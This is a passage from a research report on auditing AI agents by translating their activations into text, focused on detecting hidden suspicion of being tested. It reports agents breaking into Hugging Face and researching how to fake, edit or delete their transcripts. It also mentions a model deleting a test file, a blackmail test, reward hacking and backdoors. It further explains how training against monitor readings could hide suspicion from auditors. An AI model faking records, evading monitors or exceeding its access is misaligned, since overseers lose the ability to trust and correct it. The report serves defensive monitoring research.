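Another way to save money is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and have the verbaliser describe the average. With a window of *w* tokens, the input at layer *l* becomes

*h̄*(*t*) = (1/*w*) Σ *h*(*t* − *i*) / ‖*h*(*t* − *i*)‖, for *i* from 0 to *w* − 1

Dividing each activation vector by its length keeps an unusually long one from outweighing the others. A window of 64 tokens would cut the readings for a 100,000-token run to about 1,560.

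Averaging makes information that lasts across many tokens easier to detect and brief information harder to detect. If a window covers 16 tokens whose other contents vary independently, averaging shrinks those contents to about a quarter of their usual size, because random differences partly cancel out. Information present at all 16 tokens keeps its full size and becomes four times easier to detect, while information present at only one token shrinks to a sixteenth and becomes four times harder to detect. Real neighbouring activations resemble one another, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

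Bazzani and Mossing found both patterns in Qwen3-8B. When models had a secret word, readings from the start of the reply mentioned it far more often than readings from elsewhere, and wider windows recovered it steadily less often. When Qwen made up information for a clerical task, readings from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, so wider windows revealed it more often until the windows extended beyond the passage.

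An ordinary NLA is not trained on averaged activations, so Bazzani and Mossing trained a version in which a quarter of the examples used activations averaged over windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. With wide windows, this version recovered secret words, and concepts added by steering, more often than an ordinary NLA did. It also did about as well as the ordinary NLA on most single-token tests, so an auditor could use one NLA for both single tokens and windows.

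Nobody knows whether a suspicion of being tested would last across many tokens or appear only briefly. In the episode where Mythos Preview deleted a test file, about 10% of tokens had readings that referred to a grader, which suggests something that lasted. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but readings taken right next to that text didn't mention the suspicion. An auditor could use windows of both 16 and 256 tokens, which would take about 6,600 readings for a 100,000-token run, but a suspicion at a single token could still be lost in both.

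### Choosing where to read

Torrielli and colleagues looked for a way to pick the most useful tokens in advance. They generated 4.7 million readings, one for every token in their transcripts, using the four open-weight models with released NLAs. Two of their datasets contained prompt injections, which are text meant to make a model abandon its task for another. The others contained lies told by models and conversations in which models hid a secret word. An AI judge decided whether each reading was about the relevant threat.

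The researchers counted an audit as successful if it found at least one relevant reading, and compared its success rate with that of reading every token. When they chose 5% of tokens, they kept 99.5% of the success rate on one set of prompt injections and 95.8% on secret words. Choosing tokens at random kept 76.1% and 59.4%, respectively. On the second set of injections, both methods kept the full success rate because most readings counted as relevant. Lies were harder to find, and the chosen tokens kept only 81.3% of the success rate.

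The simplest method worked best. It ranked tokens by who had written them, which part of the conversation they belonged to and how far along they were. It usually beat signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, and it can choose tokens without access to the model.

That success may not carry over to agents, because each dataset put its threat in a fixed part of the conversation. A ranker could learn to look for an injection in the user's message, whereas an agent might become suspicious after any of several hundred tool results. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% meant about 4 to 13 readings. Torrielli and colleagues say they haven't tested longer agent transcripts.

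The same computed signal can point in opposite directions for different threats. Models were relatively certain about the next token in an injected instruction but uncertain where they were withholding a secret word. An auditor who looked for uncertainty in both cases would do worse than chance at finding the injected instructions.

A relevant reading may also be false. The judge checked only whether it was about the threat, so researchers could train a similar ranker to find mentions of tests without knowing when a model suspected one. The ranker would direct auditors to tokens where the verbaliser tends to mention tests, including tokens where those mentions are only guesses. The 5% sample was also less effective when Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant readings instead of one, keeping only 78.5% of the success rate on the first set of injections and 56.8% on secret words.

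Companies retrain their models often, and a new NLA for each version could cost more than the audit. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether they could avoid this by applying each released NLA to three retrained versions of its model, each hiding a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The right word appeared in the readings at 14% to 27% of tokens. At tokens where all three versions had processed identical text, the right word appeared in 12% to 25% of readings, and another version's word in at most 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same. The result makes frequent replacement less necessary, but doesn't guarantee that an old NLA would describe a suspicion correctly in a heavily retrained model.

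A developer can also use linear probes, which take little compute, to choose what to read. The probe runs on every token, and the NLA runs only on those with high scores. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability products, and reward hacking isn't the same as suspecting a test, but a similar filter could work for a whole agent run.

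The filter limits what the NLA can find. If a probe flags half of the runs that contain a suspicion, and the readings reveal 60% of the suspicions in the flagged runs, together they find only 30%. Devbunova found that probes for test-awareness can also respond to the format of a prompt. The NLA would then be used on text that looks like an exam. Reading a random sample of the tokens the probe didn't flag would help estimate how much it misses.

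These are the approximate costs for a run of 100,000 tokens, at 500 tokens per reading:

| Where the NLA reads | Readings | Tokens of text | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 100,000 | 50 million | Anything the verbaliser leaves out |
| 300 random tokens | 300 | 150,000 | Brief suspicions |
| Windows of 16 tokens | 6,250 | 3.1 million | Suspicions at one or two tokens |
| Windows of 256 tokens | 391 | 200,000 | Anything much shorter than the window |
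| 5% of tokens, by chat structure | 5,000 | 2.5 million | Suspicions in unexpected places |
| 1% of tokens, chosen by a probe | 1,000 | 500,000 | Whatever the probe doesn't recognise |

### Monitors in use

Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on production models on methods that translate activations into text, but these methods aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its interpretability team has made detecting unverbalised misalignment one of its main priorities.

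The more usual monitor is another language model that reads text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning it uses to plan them. Reviewing text takes much less compute than reading activations, and it can be very useful if developers enable it.

In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI wasn't running its current monitor of written reasoning at the time. According to OpenAI, that monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

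The same incident shows why a record of the text may not be enough. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful fakes, and it couldn't rule out better ones. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report or OpenAI's. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

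Reading the activations later would therefore have been difficult. To recompute an activation, researchers need the model and the exact text that it processed. If an agent has altered the transcript, they would get the activations for the altered text. Developers could avoid this by copying each token, as the model processes it, to a place that the agent can't reach. They would also need to keep the model. Saving the activations instead would take much more space. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, stored at two bytes each, one layer of a 100,000-token run would take about 1.6 gigabytes.

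The investigators might not have learned much even with the activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quoted by Henry, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. NLAs have appeared since then, but the evidence for them on long agent runs is still mostly individual cases.

### As written reasoning becomes less informative

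Developers have a reason to improve these tools soon. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

Neither finding shows that these models hide suspicions about tests. But a more capable model might silently work out what a test is for and how to pass it. Earlier models would have needed to write out several steps to do this, and a monitor could have read them.

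The UK AI Security Institute has used its independent pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make agents monitorable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

Developers' choices may make agent runs harder to read. The Information reported in September that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus (2026) argues in *Red Alert* that the technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible, and that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

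A model that does more of its reasoning internally should have more to find in its activations. But a verbaliser might still describe that reasoning incorrectly, and more capable models don't automatically solve this problem.

### When innocent readings earn a reward

A developer who finds readings that mention tests might be tempted to train the model until those readings disappear, for example by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever a reading mentions an evaluation. This would probably make the readings look better, but it could also make them useless as evidence.

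The rate of flagged runs depends on how often the model suspects a test and on how often the tool reveals the suspicion:

flagged = suspects × revealed when it suspects

Suppose a model suspects a test in 40% of runs and the readings reveal half of those suspicions, so 20% of runs are flagged. After training that penalises flags, only 2% are. The model may now suspect a test in 4% of runs, with the readings still revealing half of those suspicions. Or it may still suspect a test in 40% of runs, with the readings revealing only a twentieth of those suspicions. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not favour a real drop in suspicion over a drop in detection.

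The second outcome could happen without the model planning any deception, because training adjusts the model's parameters in whatever way raises the reward. Training might move information about tests to a layer that the NLA doesn't read, or change its form so that the verbaliser tends to describe it as something else. The model could still use the information when it acts.

Training the verbaliser on the same reward would be even worse, since it could learn to stop mentioning tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that ordinary NLA training would eventually produce a private code if it continued long enough, although they haven't seen this happen. Rewarding innocent wording would make the verbaliser more likely to drift from the ordinary meanings of words.

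A developer can also create this pressure without putting readings into the reward. If a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one whose readings show the least suspicion of being tested, that version may be the one that suspects tests least often, or the one that its NLA reads least accurately. The pressure is weaker than in training because there are only twenty versions to choose from, but it also favours models whose suspicion the NLA misses.

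It is safer to use readings to find and fix the cause of a problem. With the Russian replies, researchers used the readings to find faulty training examples, which a developer can correct without rewarding any particular reading. Developers could also keep a second tool, preferably one that reads a different layer, out of all training and model selection. If mentions of tests fell in the first tool's output but not in the second's, the model had probably become harder to read rather than less suspicious. A fall in both would be better evidence that the model had become less suspicious, although both tools could have failed for the same reason.

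### What to do with a flag

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. The right response to a reading that mentions a test depends on where the agent is working.

In a test, the flag casts doubt on a good result, so the developer should keep the run but not count it as clear evidence of good behaviour. The developer should also look for whatever made the scenario seem staged. In real use, the same flag may be more urgent, because an agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation could do real damage. A monitor should hold back any action that can't be undone until somebody has checked it. Ordinary work such as reading files could usually continue.

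Stopping every flagged run permanently would be a mistake, because most flags may be false. Suppose 1% of real runs contain a dangerous misunderstanding of this kind, and a monitor flags 60% of those runs and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 runs, it would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 11% of its flags would be right. An 11% chance is high enough to justify examining a flagged run more closely, but far too low to establish what the agent was thinking.

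At the false-alarm rate from Anthropic's check on real coding sessions, a session with 200 independent turns would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An agent monitor therefore needs a stricter rule than a single flag anywhere in the run, such as several flags close together or a flag just before a risky action.

To follow up a flag, an investigator can start by reading the 20 tokens around it, which takes only about 10,000 tokens of text and shows whether the claim recurs. They can also compare the reading with the transcript and check whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder supports it. If the motive matters, for example because a company has to decide whether to withdraw a model, the investigator should replay the run with the suspicion weakened and see whether the agent acts differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this general order, using readings to suggest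 an explanation and more demanding methods to test it.

### When the readings mention nothing

In the example with 10,000 runs, 40 of the 9,445 unflagged runs would be dangerous. That is about 0.4%, compared with 1% of all runs. The lack of a flag is therefore slightly reassuring, but it doesn't show that a run is safe.

The sample size limits what an empty result can rule out. If 300 random readings contain no mention of a test, researchers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the tokens would have produced one. In a run of 100,000 tokens, almost 1,000 could still have done so.

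An NLA might miss some suspicions even if it were applied at every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models hold some information in a form they can't put into words, and some suspicions could be like that. A model with an implanted backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) may be unable to name its trigger even when other techniques can detect it. An agent that suspects nothing can also do harm, so a monitor should watch its actions whatever the readings contain.

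An empty result is more informative when researchers know how often the monitor detects a concept that is present. To measure this, they could take finished runs of the same kind, add a vector for a known concept to the activations at a few tokens, and check how often the monitor reports it. They would have to use the same sampling rule, window and layer as in the real audit. If the monitor found the planted concept in only 30% of those runs, its failure to find a suspicion in a real run would be very weak evidence that the suspicion was absent.
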